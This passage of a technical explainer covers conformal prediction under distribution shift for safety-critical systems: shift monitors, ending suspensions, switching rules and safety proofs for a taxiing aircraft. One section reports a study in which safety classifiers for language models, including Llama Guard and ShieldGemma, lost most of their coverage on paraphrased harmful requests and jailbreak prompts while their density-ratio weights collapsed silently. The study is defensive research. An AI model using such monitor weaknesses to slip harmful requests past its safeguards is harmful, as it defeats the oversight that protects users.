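Barber and colleagues emphasise that the method requires both a true covariate shift and a good estimate of the ratio. (Their own method weights old data without a density ratio, for example by age.) After a concept shift, such as the one caused by water on the lens, no weighting of dry runs can show how large the new errors are. A finite weighted bound always equals one of the recorded scores, so it will fail every time if wet errors are larger than all of those scores.

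Reweighting also fails for inputs that were impossible under the old conditions. If snow covers the runway for the first time, no old run contains a similar image that the operator could weight more heavily. The true ratio for the new image is infinite, so the bound should be infinite too. But a capped estimate gives the image a finite weight, so the formula may return a finite bound that no data support. For shifts of unknown form, the operator has to use a robust bound and make an assumption about the size of the shift.

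Different weights are needed for a label shift, in which the frequencies of the outcomes change but the inputs that go with each outcome stay the same. During an epidemic, for example, more patients have the disease, but it causes the same symptoms. Each outcome's weight is its new frequency divided by its old one. Angelopoulos and colleagues credit this version of weighted conformal prediction to Aleksandr Podkopaev and Aaditya Ramdas (2021). To build a prediction set, the program tries each possible outcome for the new case and gives the case that outcome's weight. The new frequencies are harder to observe than new inputs, so without labels the operator has to infer them from the model's predictions and its known error rates.

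### Testing the weights during operation

*WATCH*, the monitoring method that Prinster and colleagues published in 2025, starts reweighting after a change in the inputs and then tests whether the reweighting works. It uses two test martingales, one that tests for changes in the inputs alone and needs no labels, and another that uses the prediction errors and so needs the true outcomes of new cases.

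Both monitors start with equal weights. When the input monitor passes a threshold, the program freezes the calibration set and trains a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. The program updates the estimated density ratio after each case and uses it to weight the prediction intervals. The second monitor then computes p as an ordinary test martingale does, but weights each score. If the shift is purely a covariate shift and the estimated ratio is correct, the game stays fair, so a large capital is evidence that the reweighting has failed.

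In one experiment, Prinster and colleagues used a US survey of medical spending and shifted the test cases towards younger, better-educated patients after the first 500. Spending was easier to predict for this group, so coverage under the ordinary bound rose above its 90% target, but a standard test martingale still raised an alarm. The weighted version narrowed the intervals, kept coverage at the target and raised no alarm. Results were similar for bicycle rentals, shifted towards colder and windier days, and for superconductor measurements.

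They also tested photographs with altered brightness. When the change was slight and more than half of the images were still clean, the standard monitor quickly raised an alarm and the weighted one did not. Both monitors raised an alarm when the change was severe and only 30% of the images were clean. Across several kinds of image corruption, the weighted monitor gave about a third as many unnecessary alarms as the standard one, but it had a few more missed alarms in the mildest tests.

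Weighting did not noticeably slow the detection of concept shifts. On the three tabular datasets, the weighted monitor took an average of 116 to 190 cases to raise an alarm, about as many as the standard monitor. A test that tracks the miss rate directly took 537 to 803 cases with the same 1% limit on ever raising a false alarm. When the comparison used average run length instead, the advantage over this test was much smaller, and on the bicycle data it disappeared.

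### Diagnosing the change

The two monitors together also suggest what kind of change has occurred:

| Input monitor | Weighted error monitor | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | Quiet | Covariate shift that reweighting can handle |
| Alarm | Alarm | Covariate shift too extreme to correct |
| Quiet | Alarm | Concept shift |

On the medical data, all three patterns appeared in the expected situations, but each test contained only one kind of change. Rain can alter the images and also change the errors on familiar ones, which would set off both monitors. An operator using the table would then diagnose covariate shift and might collect more images to get a better ratio, even though the calibration scores from dry weather were obsolete.

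A poor classifier can produce the same pattern. In a simulated example, a straight line could not separate old inputs from new ones, so weights from a logistic regression were wrong and the error monitor raised an alarm. Weights from a neural network were good enough to prevent the alarm. A shift can also look harmful at first and harmless later, once the classifier has seen enough new inputs.

Infinite bounds need special treatment because they never miss. When a new case's own weight is at least α of the total, *WATCH* leaves that weight out of p. This makes p smaller and speeds up the alarm, so the system cannot run for long on uninformative bounds.

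### A corrected theorem and a remaining gap

The false-alarm limit requires successive values of p to be independent. Early versions of the *WATCH* paper stated that this holds for any data distribution if the weights are correct. Prinster and colleagues have since withdrawn that claim. They report that they found the gap while using the AI model Claude Opus 5 to review the theory.

Their counterexample has three observations, each 0 or 1. The first two are fair coin flips. If they are equal, the third is another fair flip, and if they differ, the third copies the second. Each p is uniformly distributed on its own, but the second p contains information about the order of the first two observations, which helps predict the third. If a gambler bets on the third p with the function 1.5 − p whenever the second p is below 0.5, the capital grows by 8.3% on average from each such bet, even though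 the weights are exactly right. The game is therefore not fair, and Ville's inequality does not apply.

The corrected theorem adds a condition called bag sufficiency, under which a new observation may depend on the earlier values but not on their order. Independent cases under covariate shift satisfy this condition, so the correction does not affect the experiments.

Another gap is that every later p-value uses the same frozen calibration scores, so an unlucky set shifts them all in the same direction. Prinster and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem directly covers only the first case after reweighting begins. Drawing a new calibration set for each case would solve the problem but use far too much data. Otherwise, the operator has to assume that the set is large enough to represent the true distribution of scores. That is a strong assumption for an aircraft operator with an effective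 sample size of 29, and the monitor could eventually raise an alarm merely because the calibration runs were unusual.

### Weights that collapse without warning

*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) shows how reweighting can fail without any visible error. Safety classifiers are models that flag harmful requests to language models. Leong tested four of them, including Meta's Llama Guard 3 and Google's ShieldGemma, with 300 calibration cases and a 90% coverage target. After an alarm, Leong used logistic regression to estimate the density ratio from each classifier's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent a text inside the model. The weights could range from 0.1 to 10.

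For three of the four classifiers, the regression separated old texts from new ones perfectly, so it gave every calibration case the minimum weight of 0.1. Equal weights have almost the same effect as no weights. When the new texts were paraphrased harmful requests, Llama Guard's coverage fell from 89% to 17.5%, and reweighting raised it by only 1.5 points. For the fourth classifier, a fine-tuned DeBERTa model, the weights still varied on the same texts, and reweighting raised coverage from 39.5% to 78.5%.

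The effective sample size did not reveal the problem. In the collapsed cases it was about 300 out of 300, which would normally mean that no data had been lost.

Llama Guard's embeddings have 4,096 dimensions and ShieldGemma's have 3,584, so with a few hundred texts a regression can find a direction that separates any two groups. Leong reduced the embeddings to 32 dimensions with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions of greatest variation. On a collection of publicly known jailbreak prompts, this raised Llama Guard's coverage from 55.5% to 88.5% and ShieldGemma's from 69.0% to 89.5%. The effective sample sizes fell to about 20 and 85, respectively, because the weights now varied. With 64 dimensions ShieldGemma's weights collapsed again, and with 128 both models' weights did. Leong did not test whether the reduction restores coverage on the other kinds of shift.

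A control experiment supports this explanation for one of the other classifiers, Text-Moderation. Leong randomly divided texts from the same source into two groups, so there was no shift between them. The regression still identified the group correctly for 94% of its training texts, but it did little better than chance on held-out texts. About 30% of the weights fell to the minimum. An operator can run the same check by holding out some old and new inputs when training the classifier that tells them apart. If that classifier separates only its training inputs, it has overfitted. If it also separates the held-out inputs perfectly, the old and new data may not overlap at all.

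The coverage gains are weak evidence about covariate shift in particular. All the calibration texts were harmless and all the texts after the change were harmful, so the mix of labels changed along with the wording. Leong also did not measure the size of the prediction sets. A set that contains both "harmful" and "harmless" always covers the truth, so some of the extra coverage may have come from these uninformative sets.

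The implementation also left out a safeguard of the original method by giving every new text a weight of 1 instead of its own density ratio. After a collapse, the 300 old weights add up to 30, so the new text had only 1/31, or about 3%, of the total. A text that the regression classifies as certainly new should have had the maximum weight of 10, or 25% of the total. Because that exceeds the permitted miscoverage of 10%, the prediction set would have contained every label, and the failure would have been obvious.

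## How can one tell that the change has ended?

A suspension can end in two ways. The operator can reinstate the old bound if the old conditions return, or, if new conditions settle, calibrate a new bound on data that will stay representative. Neither is justified just because the monitor has stopped raising alarms. After an afternoon shower, the operator needs evidence that errors are again staying within 0.8 m, while in a rainy season the operator needs evidence that next week's rain will resemble this week's.

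### Why a quiet monitor proves little

A monitor based on ranks compares each new score with all the scores so far, including those from after the change. As rainy runs accumulate, another one no longer looks unusual. This happened in Vovk and colleagues' wine experiments, where each monitor processed 1,100 white wines and then 1,599 red ones. With the absolute prediction error as the score, one of three monitors stopped gaining evidence around observation 2,000. The wines were still red, but red wines had become "a new normal" for that monitor.

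The same would happen at the invented airport. Suppose every wet run has a larger error than all 199 dry ones. The first few wet runs each multiply the capital by almost 1.5. After 199 wet runs, half the record is wet and the average factor has fallen to 1.25. After about 2,500 wet runs, the capital typically starts to shrink, even though it is still raining just as hard. With a milder change, the capital starts to shrink sooner.

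A high capital doesn't indicate current conditions either. When Vovk and colleagues used the signed error instead of its absolute value, the capital reached about 10⁷⁰. On data that never change, their betting strategy would take about 40,000 bottles to fall from 10⁷⁰ to 100. If white wines returned, the monitor would therefore stay above its threshold for a very long time.

A monitor raises an alarm only when there is enough evidence of a difference, so an absence of alarms may be due to too little data and doesn't establish that the change has ended. To end a suspension, the operator has to assume that the system is unsafe until the data show otherwise.

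### Testing whether the old bound holds again

The most direct way to test whether the change has ended is to check the old bound on new labelled runs. This requires as many runs as calibrating a new bound, but the runs only test a bound that was fixed in advance. Fifty-nine independent runs without a miss support miscoverage of at most 5% with 95% confidence, as do 93 runs with at most one miss.

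Passing the test shows that the bound holds, even if the runway is still damp. This is enough for the safety argument, which depends on the errors rather than the weather.

A fail is much harder to interpret. If the runway is completely dry and the bound covers exactly 95% of runs, the 59-run test has only about a 5% chance of passing, because the true miss rate is exactly at the limit. The operator can improve the odds by testing whether runs stay within the 1.0 m that the controller tolerates. If 98% of dry runs do, the chance of passing is 30% with 59 runs and no permitted misses, 44% with 93 runs and one permitted miss, and 70% with 181 runs and four permitted misses.

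At six labelled runs a day, collecting 181 runs takes a month of dry weather, which is too long to wait after a single shower. For short disturbances, operators need physical evidence too. If a technician finds water on the lens and wipes it off, there is good reason to expect the old error distribution to return, provided nothing else had changed.

### Testing without a fixed number of runs

The count of 59 is valid only if the operator chooses it before the first run. Suppose an operator who sees a miss extends the test to 93 runs, where one miss is allowed, and after another miss to 124, where two are allowed. If the bound's true miss rate is 5%, each test alone has at most a 5% chance of passing it, but the chance of passing at least one is 7.5% for the first two tests and 9.3% for all three. An operator who kept extending the test without limit would eventually pass the bound.

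*Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* warns of the same problem in monitors that repeat an ordinary test as data arrive. Standard corrections for multiple tests are too conservative because they ignore the large overlap between the data in successive tests. The paper instead uses confidence sequences, which give a new limit after every run. With a chosen probability, such as 95%, all the limits in a sequence are correct at once, so the operator can check them and stop at any time.

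The betting test described earlier for accepting a new bound can produce such a sequence. The program runs the test for every possible miss rate m, substituting m for 0.05 in the formula. The upper limit on the true miss rate is the largest m for which the capital has never reached 20. With a bet size of λ = 0.5 and no misses, this limit is 10.4% after 59 runs, 5% after 122 and 3% after 200.

*Tracking the risk* uses a lower bound on the current risk because its purpose is to detect harm. Testing whether the risk has fallen back to an acceptable level requires an upper bound. The paper also has a version for conditions that keep changing, which bounds the average risk over all runs so far. This average can hide a relapse: if 180 runs have a miss rate of 1% and the next 20 have a miss rate of 30%, the average is only 3.9%. An operator who relies on this version should also run a separate test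 on recent data.

### Testing whether new conditions have settled

If the rain continues, the operator can restart the monitor with a capital of 1 and an empty record, using only runs from after the alarm. The dry runs then no longer affect the ranks, so a large capital is evidence that conditions are still changing.

Low capital is little evidence that the change has ended unless the operator also knows how much drift the test could have missed. Suppose the rain becomes heavier, and one in ten of the runs that would have had an ordinary error now has an error among the worst 5%. The miss rate rises from 5% to 14.5%. With the betting function 1.5 − p, the capital would typically keep shrinking slightly, even if the program ranked each run only against those from before the increase, because the gains from the few bad runs don't make up for the small average loss on the rest. The monitor could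 go indefinitely without raising an alarm while the miss rate was almost three times its target.

Betting directly on misses works better for this kind of change. With the best possible stake, a test of whether more than 5% of runs exceed a fixed bound would reach a capital of 100 after about 72 runs if the miss rate had risen to 14.5%. If it had risen half as much, to 9.75%, the test would take about 245 runs. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) reports a similar relation for its detector, whose expected delay varies inversely with the increase in the model's expected loss. No finite test can rule out all drift, so an operator should report the test's sensitivity along with its result. For example, the operator might report that the test detected no drift in 100 runs and that a rise in the miss rate from 5% to 15% would probably have set off the alarm.

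Ordinary daily variation can also disturb the test. If errors are always larger in the evening, the runs are not exchangeable even in steady rain. Vovk and colleagues suggest adding new data in randomly shuffled batches. Shuffling each day's runs would remove the daily pattern but would also hide a real drift within the day.

The operator can use the same runs for the stability test and for the new bound. In steady conditions, a monitor with a threshold of 100 has at most a 1% chance of raising an alarm. Accepting a calibration set only when there is no alarm can therefore raise the miss rate from 5% to at most 0.05/0.99, or 5.05%.

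### Drift that never ends

Some changes never end. Tyres wear, lenses become scratched and paint fades, so every calibration set is slightly out of date. Barber and colleagues give recent data more weight to account for this. A run that is j runs old gets the weight ρʲ, where ρ is slightly less than 1, and the new run gets a weight of 1. The program then calculates a weighted bound in the same way as with density ratios.

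Suppose that the runs are independent and that the total variation distance between the current distribution and an earlier one is at most ε for each run of age. Barber and colleagues prove that the loss of coverage is at most

2ε/(1 − ρ)

With a drift of 1 percentage point per 100 runs (ε = 0.0001), the loss is at most 2 points for ρ = 0.99 and at most 0.5 points for ρ = 0.96. But the lower ρ also reduces the effective sample size from about 199 to 49, which makes the bound less stable. For 95% coverage, ρ must be above 0.95, because otherwise the new run's weight is too large for a finite bound.

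Here ε is the drift between one labelled run and the next. If only six of the airport's 500 daily runs have labels, ε includes the drift over about 83 runs. More frequent labels reduce the possible loss even if conditions drift at the same speed.

Age weighting is much less useful after a sudden change. If the change happened k labelled runs ago, the loss of coverage is at most ρᵏ. With ρ = 0.99, this limit is still 37 percentage points after 100 runs and takes about 390 runs to fall below 2 points. An operator who discards all the old data needs only 19 new runs for an average guarantee of 95%, as long as the new conditions are steady.

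Barber and colleagues tested age weighting on simulated data with a coverage target of 90% and ρ = 0.99. Under gradual drift, ordinary conformal prediction covered 83.8% of cases on average, and age weighting raised this to 88.8%. When they also gave recent data more weight in fitting the prediction model, coverage reached 90.7% and the intervals became 7% narrower than the ordinary ones. In a simulation with two sudden changes, the combined method covered 90.6% of cases, compared with 83.5% for ordinary conformal prediction. After each change, its coverage was above the target for a while, because the model had adapted but the calibration data still included some large, old errors.

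The results on real data were similar. For electricity transfers between two Australian states from 1996 to 1999, the combined method raised coverage from 85.2% to 89.3%. In simulated data without drift, the weights made the intervals only about 3% wider.

The guarantee requires weights that do not depend on the data, so an operator who lowers ρ after a bad week can no longer rely on it. The operator also has to assume a value for ε. Barber and colleagues argue that a rough idea of the drift is enough to choose sensible weights, but guaranteeing a specific coverage in a safety argument requires a numerical value.

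### Conditions that come back

Rain, snow and darkness recur, so the operator doesn't need to recalibrate from scratch each time. An airport could store separate calibration sets for dry, wet and snowy runways and switch between them. This works if the new conditions resemble those in the stored set. A wet calibration set from summer drizzle may not cover a winter storm, so the operator should still test the stored bound on a few new runs.

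Sun and Yu (2025), in *Conformal Prediction for Time-series Forecasting with Change Points*, automate the switching for forecasts. Their method, CPTC, relies on a model that treats a time series as moving between a small number of states, such as day and night, and estimates the probability of each state at every step. The method then works as follows:

1. For each possible state, compute a prediction interval from the scores stored for that state.
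2. Starting with the most probable state, select states until their probabilities add up to at least 1 − α. The final prediction set combines the intervals of these states.
3. When the true outcome arrives, draw a state at random according to the estimated probabilities and add the new score to its store.
4. Adjust that state's working value of α as adaptive conformal inference does.

Suppose a weather station gives probabilities of 70% for a wet runway, 28% for a dry one and 2% for a snowy one. With α = 0.05, the method combines the wet and dry intervals and ignores snow. For the aircraft, both intervals have the same centre, so the combined interval is the larger one. If the chosen bound misses every snowy run and 5% of the others, the total miss rate is 6.9%. Later adjustments of α have to correct for the excess over 5%.

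Sun and Yu compared CPTC with several other methods, including adaptive conformal inference (ACI), on three synthetic and three real datasets. The target was 90%:

| Data | ACI coverage | ACI width | CPTC coverage | CPTC width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball, noisy measurements | 89.8% | 3.85 | 90.2% | 3.71 |
| Bouncing ball, noisy motion | 89.4% | 2.27 | 90.5% | 1.76 |
| System with three states | 89.9% | 6.40 | 95.0% | 2.45 |
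| Road traffic | 90.0% | 27.81 | 92.4% | 7.92 |
| Electricity demand | 89.8% | 45.74 | 91.2% | 139.75 |
| Honey bee movements | 86.3% | 4.79 | 92.6% | 0.79 |

On five of the six datasets, ACI's average coverage was already close to 90%. Its main weakness was uneven coverage over time. In the electricity example that Sun and Yu plot, it covered too many cases at night and too few during the transitions between day and night. CPTC avoided much of this by anticipating the change, and its intervals were narrower on every dataset except electricity.

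The state estimates don't have to be very accurate. When Sun and Yu gave CPTC the wrong state half the time on the synthetic data, coverage changed by less than 0.2 points and the intervals became 4–11% wider than with the correct states. However, CPTC only guarantees the average miss rate over a long period. It adapts slowly if the states change often or unpredictably, because each state needs enough of its own data. A condition that has never occurred before has no stored scores, so the first snowfall still requires a suspension.

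### Rules for switching back

Stored calibrations can make a return almost immediate, but the system may then switch back and forth too often. In the original Simplex architecture, the simple backup controller keeps control for good once it has taken over, according to Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*. They propose two rules for handing control back to the more capable controller:

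- Simulate the capable controller for a fixed number of steps, and hand back control only if it would not trigger another switch in that time. They used this rule for an inverted pendulum and an artificial pancreas.
- Hand back control only when the system is at least a chosen distance from the states that would trigger a switch. They used this rule for a rover among obstacles.

Both rules for returning to normal operation require more than that the condition for leaving it no longer holds. If the system left and returned at the same boundary, small movements around it could make the system switch constantly. Phan and colleagues found that the exact number of steps or distance made little difference. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* also uses separate boundaries. The system leaves normal control at the edge of one region and returns only inside a smaller one, whose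 size the engineers chose by experiment.

Another option is a minimum waiting time. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, derived one for a delivery robot that had to stay within 1 m of its path. They simulated the backup controller from 11,907 starting states on 100 paths each. The controller needed up to 12.45 seconds to bring the robot back to the path from the states where they allowed it to take over, so they set the minimum wait after every switch to 12.45 seconds.

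The wait kept the robot safe but removed almost all of the learned controller's speed advantage on a track with sharp turns. The learned controller alone averaged 0.73 m/s and strayed up to 1.38 m from the path. The combined system strayed at most 0.71 m but averaged 0.492 m/s, compared with 0.490 m/s for the backup alone. On a gently curved track, where the backup was hardly needed, the combined system was about as fast as the learned controller.

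Jäger and colleagues' 2026 system, which switches between several verified controllers, replaces the fixed wait with a condition on the robot's position and heading. The robot returns to normal control as soon as it enters a region where they have proved the backup stable. In an idealised simulation, recovery took about 2.5 seconds on average and never more than 4.45. On a real urban track, the longest intervention in three runs lasted 1.05 seconds, excluding those at the start and end of the route. In one test, a jump in the planned path caused a false alarm that lasted one control period (0.05 seconds). With a fixed wait of 12.45 seconds, it would have lasted about 250 times as long.

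The 2026 system can also require the robot to go further into the region before it returns. Shrinking the return threshold to 90% or 80% of its full value had no systematic effect in simulation. Jäger and colleagues suggest this is because the return region already lies well inside the larger region the robot must not leave. The setting could matter more for systems without such a gap.

All these rules depend on knowing the vehicle's state. If the camera lens is smeared, they could permit a return while the aircraft is well off the centreline. The operator therefore needs an independent position measurement, such as GPS, and separate evidence that the camera works again.

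### How long to wait

The best waiting time for a whole suspension depends on how often short lulls interrupt the bad conditions. Suppose a rainy period at the airport contains nine lulls of 10 minutes each, followed by 20 dry hours. The operator has a stored dry calibration and a sensor that shows when the runway is dry. Compare three waiting times:

| Wait after the runway dries | Returns to normal operation | Dry hours used |
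|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 21.5 |
| 30 minutes | 1 | 19.5 |
| 10 hours | 1 | 10 |

Waiting 30 minutes avoids nine of the ten returns and gives up only 9% of the usable time. Waiting 10 hours uses up half of the long dry period and avoids no more returns. A wait is most useful if it is longer than nearly all the lulls but much shorter than a typical dry period. If the chance of rain in the next hour is the same however long it has been dry, waiting reduces the number of returns and the usable time by the same proportion.

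Frequent returns also increase risk. If the operator relies on the monitor to detect that the rain has resumed, at least twelve wet runs occur under the dry bound before each alarm. Ten returns could therefore lead to 120 or more such runs, compared with about a dozen for a single return.

An operator who tracks errors directly can use a confidence sequence to set different conditions for leaving normal operation and returning to it. The system leaves when the lower limit on the miss rate rises above 5%, and returns when the upper limit falls below 5%. While 5% lies between the limits, the system stays in its current mode. More data bring the limits closer together, which shortens the wait without making the system react to every miss.

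After dry conditions return, the operator should restart the monitor with a capital of 1 and remove the wet runs from its record. If 199 wet runs stay in the record with the 199 dry ones, the next rain will look less unusual. Even if every new wet run is worse than all the dry ones, the alarm will typically take about 22 runs instead of 12.

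## Does the safety proof of the whole system still hold with the new error bound?

Suppose the operator has collected enough wet runs to calculate a valid new bound of 1.3 m. The engineers proved the controller safe only for camera errors up to 1.0 m, so before the suspension can end, someone has to show that the aircraft also stays safe with errors up to 1.3 m, or change how it operates.

### A proof with a condition

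The original safety argument uses assume-guarantee reasoning. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) describes the simplest form. Engineers prove that one component has a property P as long as an assumption A holds, then show separately that the rest of the system makes A true. Here, P is that the aircraft stays on the runway, and A is that the camera's position error never exceeds 1.0 m. The dry calibration set showed that A holds in at least 95% of dry runs.

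The old proof covers every error up to 1.0 m, so it still holds if the new bound is 0.9 m. If the new bound is 1.3 m, the old proof still applies to runs whose errors stay within 1.0 m. If 85% of wet runs meet that condition, at least 85% of wet runs are safe. The others may also be safe, but the old proof doesn't cover them.

Engineers can also work backwards from the safety requirement to the assumption. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) does this for TaxiNet, with the requirement that the aircraft stay within 8 m of the centreline and 35 degrees of its direction. The analysis first lets the network's estimates be arbitrarily wrong, then derives the restrictions on them that would keep the aircraft safe.

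An assumption about a perception system is often called a perception contract. The contract can specify both the size of the error and the conditions in which the assumption applies. *Refining Perception Contracts* (2023) builds these contracts for an aircraft landing on a runway and a drone flying through gates, and its method can also find conditions, such as a low sun, that could make the system unsafe. However, as *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* acknowledges, engineers can check whether a complex perception system meets its contract only by testing it. Statistical methods attach a probability to the result. In *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023) trained a model to produce a set that contains the true state with high probability. A quadcopter that used these sets landed safely on its pad, while one without them did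 not.

### Slower speeds and narrower conditions

If the new bound is too large for the old proof, driving more slowly may help. Suppose a run is safe if the aircraft stays within 1.5 m of the centreline, and its deviation is at most the camera's error plus the distance it drifts sideways before the controller corrects it. At the normal speed of 10 m/s the drift is 0.5 m, which leaves 1.0 m for the camera. If drift is proportional to speed, engineers can calculate the highest safe speed for each error bound in advance:

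| Error bound | Highest safe speed |
|---|---|
| 1.0 m | 10 m/s |
| 1.1 m | 8 m/s |
| 1.2 m | 6 m/s |
| 1.3 m | 4 m/s |
| 1.4 m | 2 m/s |

With a bound of 1.3 m, the aircraft can taxi at 4 m/s. A bound of 1.23 m falls between two rows, so the operator uses the row for 1.3 m. At 1.5 m or more, no speed is safe.

In a real system, each row could take days to compute, so it makes sense to compute the rows before deployment. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (2021) reports that a grid search, which tries many values in turn, is typically enough to find assumptions under which a proof succeeds. Choosing the row after calibration adds no statistical risk, because an error within the calculated bound is also within the bound for that row. But this assumes the camera's errors are no larger at the new speed.

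The operator can also restrict operation to milder conditions, for example by allowing camera-guided taxiing only in light rain. The operator must then compute the new bound from calibration runs in light rain alone. The definition of light rain, such as a maximum rain gauge reading, should be set before anyone looks at the errors. Otherwise, it would be easy to choose a limit that happens to exclude the worst runs in the sample.

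### Adding up failure probabilities

The controller's proof requires the camera's error to stay within the bound for the whole run, but a bound calibrated on single images does not ensure this. If the errors of the 600 images in a one-minute run were independent, a bound that covers 95% of images would hold for all 600 with probability 0.95⁶⁰⁰, or less than one in ten trillion. Real errors tend to cluster in bad runs, so the probability is higher, but we can't calculate how much higher from the single-image figure alone.

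The union bound can extend a guarantee for single images to a whole run. It states that the probability of at least one failure is at most the sum of the individual probabilities. Keeping the total at 5% over 600 time steps limits each step's miss rate to 0.05/600, or one in 12,000. Each run supplies one score per time step, so the operator would need at least 11,999 runs, or 2,000 wet days, instead of the 19 needed with one score per run. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) also reports that dividing the permitted miss rate among time steps makes the bounds too conservative to be practical on long runs.

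The union bound works much better for a few components. Suppose the aircraft's proof also assumes that the speed measurement and the tyres' grip stay within their limits, and each does so in 99% of runs. If the camera's miss rate is 5%, adding the three failure rates shows that at most 7% of runs violate any assumption. This is only slightly higher than the 6.9% expected if the failures were independent, and it remains valid when they are related, as they may be in rain. To bring the total back to 5%, the operator can lower the camera's allowed miss rate to 3%, which raises the minimum calibration set from 19 runs to 33.

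Recalibrating the camera restores only one of these assumptions. If rain has reduced the tyres' grip below the limit the proof assumes, the proof no longer holds, even with a perfect camera. *Confidence Composition* therefore divides a proof's assumptions into parts that separate monitors can check, then combines the monitors' confidence in each part. A single monitor for all the assumptions would be much harder to build.

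### Proving a racing car safe

Geng and colleagues show how to turn a calibrated error bound into a safety guarantee for a whole system. Their method uses reachability analysis, which computes every state a vehicle could reach given its starting positions and the permitted errors. If none of these states is unsafe, the vehicle can become unsafe only if an error exceeds its bound. So if the bound holds throughout a run with probability 1 − α, the system is safe with at least that probability.

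A single bound for the whole route would be unnecessarily large if most of the errors occur in a few places. Geng and colleagues divide the vehicle's possible states into regions and calibrate a separate bound for each, using the largest error in each run while the vehicle is in that region. They divide α among the regions so the union bound gives the intended guarantee for the whole run. *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2025) introduced an earlier version of this method.

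The method was tested on a simulated one-tenth-scale racing car that uses LiDAR, a laser sensor, to drive around a corner. The perception system was least accurate near the corner. One set of 1,000 runs was used to choose the regions, another 1,000 to calibrate the bounds and 2,000 for testing. With nine regions and a 95% target, the errors stayed within their bounds in 97.5% of test runs, and the analysis proved that the car would stay at least 20.95 cm from the walls. The best existing method tested, which varies the bound over time instead of by region, gave a proven distance of 19.99 cm.

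The proofs took a long time to compute. This car always steers as far left or right as it can, depending on its estimated position and heading. When the possible estimates allow either command, the analysis has to follow both, and the number of branches can grow exponentially. To limit this growth, Geng and colleagues merge similar branches into one larger set that contains them all. Merging saves time, but it adds states that the car could never reach:

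| Maximum number of branches | Proven distance from the walls | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 8.99 cm | 49 hours |
| 50 | 19.92 cm | 74 hours |
| 100 | 20.95 cm | 109 hours |
| 500 | 20.95 cm | 336 hours |

A limit of 100 branches gave the same distance as 500 in a third of the time. But 109 hours of computation could add more than four days to a suspension, unless the operator can divide the work among several computers. If only one region's bound has increased, engineers can keep the results for the part of the route before the vehicle first reaches that region and recompute only the rest.

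Geng and colleagues also tested a situation closer to the rainy runway. In the mountain car problem, a car with a weak engine has to roll back and forth to gain enough speed to climb a hill. They trained a neural network to estimate the car's position from clear images, then blurred the images and calibrated the error bounds on the blurred runs. With seven regions, the errors stayed within the bounds in 95.2% of test runs, and the computed ranges of positions and speeds were 21% smaller in total than with the best time-based bounds. But the proof took 256 hours instead of 48. With only two regions, the ranges were larger than with the time-based bounds.

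If puddles cover only part of the route, separate bounds could let the taxiing aircraft slow down only on that part. But they would require more calibration runs. If nine regions shared a miss rate of 5% equally, each would need at least 179 runs, which would take 30 wet days to collect.

The racing car's proof also assumes that its tyres never slip, so on a wet floor, recalibrating the LiDAR bounds would not be enough to make the proof valid.

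### When the new bound changes the data

Geng and colleagues collected all their data with the same controller they verified. If a new bound makes the aircraft drive differently, the calibration runs no longer represent how it drives, as in the earlier example of the controller that failed on every run.

For a milder example, suppose the controller plans for a camera error of r metres. A larger r makes the controller steer more cautiously, which exposes the camera to views it handles less well. The 95% bound on the resulting errors is 0.84 + 0.3r metres. If the controller plans for 1.0 m, the new data give a bound of 1.14 m. If it then plans for 1.14 m, the correct bound rises to 1.18 m. Repeated recalibration moves the bound towards 1.2 m, where the planned error and the measured bound agree. Until then, each new bound is slightly too small for the controller that uses it. If the factor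 on r were above 1, each correction would be larger than the last and the bound would never converge.

Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, give a formula for the allowance described earlier, which keeps the guarantee valid from one round to the next. Let r be the current bound, q the bound calculated from new data, and κ the most that a run's score can change for each unit of change in the bound. The next bound r′ has to satisfy

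r′ ≥ q + κ|r′ − r|

If κ is below 1, the smallest solution is (q − κr)/(1 − κ) when q is larger than r, and (q + κr)/(1 + κ) otherwise. In the example, κ = 0.3, r = 1.0 and q = 1.14, so the next bound is 0.84/0.7 = 1.2 m, which is immediately large enough.

In a simulation of a car and a pedestrian who moves away from it, this rule kept coverage at the 90% target while the safety distance shrank from a cautious starting value and settled. Each round used 1,000 new runs. Ordinary recalibration without the allowance reduced coverage almost to zero in the early rounds, and coverage recovered only after the distance had settled.

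### When repeated recalibration settles

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues prove that their bounds settle near a fixed value if κ is below 1/3. In each round, the distance from that value shrinks by a factor of at least (1 − κ)/(2κ), apart from calibration errors due to limited data. If these errors never exceed C, the distance is eventually at most C/(1 − 3κ). For κ = 0.3 this is 10C, so errors of 1 cm could keep the bound up to 10 cm from the fixed value.

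This condition is sufficient but not necessary. In a second simulation, a drone flew among five others with κ set to 0.6, and its safety distance still fell from 8 m and settled at about 1 m. No method caused a collision in this test. The other drones had learned to avoid collisions, so changes in the first drone's behaviour hardly affected them.

The limit on κ may be hard to establish for a real vehicle. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues (2026) apply the same rule to controllers with a margin for errors in their model of the system. They calculate κ from how strongly the system and controller react to small changes, but one factor grows exponentially with the length of the run. For a taxi run of several minutes, the calculated κ could easily exceed 1 even if the aircraft's behaviour changed very little. Engineers can estimate that factor from data instead, but the guarantee then holds with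 somewhat lower confidence.

*Who Moved My Distribution?* uses a simpler method that recalibrates in rounds, each time taking a weighted average of the old and new bounds. The process provably converges if any change in the data, through its effect on the bound, leads to a smaller change in the next round's data. However, the safety guarantee applies only after convergence. In a simulation of three vehicles reacting to each other, the bounds from a single calibration missed 40.4% of positions, against a target of 10%. Four rounds of recalibration reduced this to 11.0%, or 7.1% when the prediction model was also retrained. Without retraining, the bounds started to change again in later rounds, so an operator who stopped after the fourth would have wrongly concluded that they had settled.

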